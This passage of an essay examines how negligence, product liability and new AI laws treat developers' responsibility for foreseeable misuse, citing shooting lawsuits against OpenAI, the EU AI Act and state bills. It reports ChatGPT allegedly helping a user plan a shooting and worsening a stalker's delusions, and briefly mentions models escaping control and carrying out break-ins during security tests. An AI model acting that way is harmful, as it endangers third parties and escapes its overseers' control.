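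The decision covers only copyright, and it rested partly on the majority's reluctance to create kinds of liability that Congress had not expressly provided. Victims of a shooting or a data theft usually sue under negligence or product liability law, where foreseeing misuse can be enough for liability.

### Foreseeable misuse in negligence and product liability

A person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and caused her harm by failing to take reasonable care. What the defendant was aiming at hardly matters. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known version of the test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is negligent if he omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by its size, *L*:

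*B* < *P* × *L*

Courts rarely calculate with the formula, but it can be applied to the filter that reduced a model's benefit by 5 and cut the expected harm from 50 to 10. The filter imposes a burden of 5 and reduces expected harm by 40, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. The formula counts unintended harm in full, without the discount that premise 2 suggests.

Developers often can't avoid liability by arguing that a criminal user broke the chain of causation if the crime is what the precaution should have prevented. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a defendant who is negligent because someone was likely to act in a certain way is not relieved of liability by that act, even if it is a crime. For example, a hotel that issues the same key for every room can't avoid liability for a theft by blaming the thief. However, the defendant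 must have owed a duty, and American courts do not generally require people to protect strangers from criminals.

Product liability also depends on what manufacturers can foresee. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that the company had a duty to design for collisions because they are a foreseeable result of normal driving. General Motors had argued that it had no such duty because collisions were not an intended use. Under the later *Restatement (Third)*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. For a general model, that alternative might be a filter on the training data or a system that detects dangerous requests.

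Whether a model counts as a product is less settled. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a boy who had used a chatbot. She allowed the claims for alleged defects in the app, not for the ideas its characters expressed.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model bill that would define frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It makes an exception where a third party has substantially altered the model. A developer that publishes its weights might therefore escape liability once somebody retrains the model to remove its safeguards, although such retraining is cheap and foreseeable.

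### Foreseeing a kind of attack and foreseeing an attack

Lawsuits over a shooting at Florida State University test how much a developer has to foresee. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people there and wounded several others. One victim's widow sued OpenAI. Her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), describes months of conversations between ChatGPT and the accused, a student at the university. It alleges that he discussed his loneliness, suicide and earlier school shootings, and uploaded photographs of guns. It says he also asked how many victims would attract national news coverage, when the student union was busiest and what would happen if there were a shooting at the university. ChatGPT answered and did not refer the conversations to a human reviewer.

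The complaint alleges that OpenAI should have expected its product to help some people commit crimes, since people in the industry had warned of such harm. It separately alleges that this student's conversations, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was planning to hurt people.

The widow of a man killed in the Florida State University shooting says that OpenAI "knew this would happen" (Martin, 2026, *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting*). OpenAI, which has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the attack, says it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Both could be right, because OpenAI may have known that someone would eventually use ChatGPT to plan a shooting without knowing that this student was doing so.

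OpenAI's argument is strong against a claim that it should have warned the police, because a company cannot report a plan it does not know about. The argument is much weaker against a claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT badly. Negligence usually requires only that the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the date or the victim, just as General Motors did not know who would crash.

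What a company could have known also depends on what it chose to look for. The complaint argues that OpenAI could have built ChatGPT to recognise a pattern across conversations and pass it to a person. OpenAI's ignorance is a poor excuse if it could reasonably have done so.

But such a system could easily flag many innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a billion people use a chatbot and one in ten million is planning a shooting. If the system flags all of them and one in 10,000 innocent users, it would flag 100 people who are planning shootings and about 100,000 who are not. Human reviewers could clear most of the innocent users without involving the police, but only by reading their private conversations.

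OpenAI has another defence, which does not depend on foresight. A spokesman quoted in PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* said that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. This suggests that ChatGPT added little to what the gunman could have done alone. The defence does not answer the complaint about the pattern of questions, because a librarian who heard them all from one reader would have reason to worry, even if the library's books contained every answer.

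Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports that the state accuses the company of aiding and abetting mass shooters. The attorney general's office is conducting a criminal investigation too, and the attorney general has said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. Under a rule like the Model Penal Code's, a person who gave the same answers would be an accomplice only if he meant to help with the killing, so prosecutors would have to prove much more than that OpenAI expected some users to be violent.

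Plaintiffs in two other cases say OpenAI knew about the particular user. A shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province's lawsuit alleges that staff had flagged the shooter's conversations as dangerous and recommended telling the police, but that the company's leaders refused. If that is true, OpenAI cannot say it foresaw only a general risk of this kind of attack.

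OpenAI has therefore argued instead that it had no duty to warn. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported dozens of motions to dismiss in September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), citing TechCrunch, describes further arguments in December. OpenAI denies that it has the duty a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person". The comparison draws on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim.

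OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures are evidence of care in answering her, but they also suggest that OpenAI's systems had a great deal of information about how dangerous she was.

In the other case, a woman says that ChatGPT worsened her stalker's delusions. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her claim that the company had once deactivated the man's account for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". She also says that OpenAI failed to warn the people named in his chat logs. If she is right, OpenAI had identifiable people to warn and would find it harder to distinguish its position from the psychotherapist's.

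### Laws and bills about AI

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Article 3(12) defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as stated in instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider could narrow that purpose by writing careful instructions, so the Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3(13) defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

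For general models, the provider's purpose matters much less. Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, the provider must then test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the law takes this approach because such models can pose threats through their capabilities regardless of intended use. The duties are the same whether hacking skill was a by-product or the result of targeted training. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later.

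California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also depends on what developers can foresee. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

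The California law excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form, which resembles OpenAI's argument about the Florida shooting. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million, but the law does not give victims a new right to compensation.

An Illinois bill would give much more weight to a developer's state of mind. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that such harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. A merely negligent developer could therefore remain liable for a small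 theft but not for a catastrophe, which is hard to justify.

The protection may be narrower than it seems. According to the bill's text on the Illinois General Assembly's website, the safety protocol must describe how the developer reduces "reasonably foreseeable critical harms". A developer that lists a danger in its protocol and then ignores it has consciously disregarded a risk, which is much closer to recklessness than to negligence.

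The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026, would impose a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to the lawyer Stone in *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that were before Congress in early December, including the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act. None of the three is law, and all would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models.

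The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a developer's lack of intent would no longer be a defence. The rule would apparently cover incidents like the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests, in which nobody had misused the model.

### Why a court may ignore what a developer wanted

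A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would make developers strictly liable, regardless of fault, for catastrophic harm that their frontier models caused. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. Elm would owe no more for such harm than Dogwood, the imaginary company that regrets its model's hacking skill.

One reason for such a rule is that fault is hard to prove. In an earlier debate about European liability law, the Future of Life Institute argued that people harmed by general-purpose systems would struggle to get the evidence if they had to show fault. Outsiders can't check how a company trained its model, so a developer that had aimed for a dangerous skill could deny it with little risk of being contradicted.

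The other reason for strict liability is deterrence. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill says it would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. In the filter example, if victims could prove negligence only one time in twenty, a company without the filter would expect to pay 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5, which is less than the 5 it would lose by installing it. Under strict liability, if victims could always prove that the model caused their harm, the company would expect to pay 50 without the filter. With the filter, it would lose 5 and expect to pay 10, a total of 15. The company would then have a good reason to be careful, but it would still expect to pay 10 after taking every reasonable precaution, even if nobody thought it had done anything wrong.

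A defendant can also win without being innocent, because indifference can deserve blame without creating liability. Even Justice Sotomayor, who would have allowed other routes to liability, found that the music companies had at most shown Cox to be "indifferent" to piracy.

Even the grades of criminal fault are only a rough measure of blame. In *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability*, Antill contrasts them with the view, widespread among philosophers, that culpability depends on how well a person responds to reasons. Suppose Dogwood is practically certain that thefts will follow its release, but spends heavily to prevent as many as it can. Gorse thinks thefts are only likely and does nothing because it does not care. Dogwood's state of mind is more serious under the Code, but Gorse has responded far worse to the reasons for protecting people.

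Aims can matter again when a court decides how much a defendant should pay. American courts sometimes add punitive damages to compensation, generally when a defendant acted out of malice or with reckless indifference to other people. Dogwood and Elm might owe the clinic's patients the same compensation, but a jury could make Elm pay much more if it read emails in which Elm's managers hoped for thefts.
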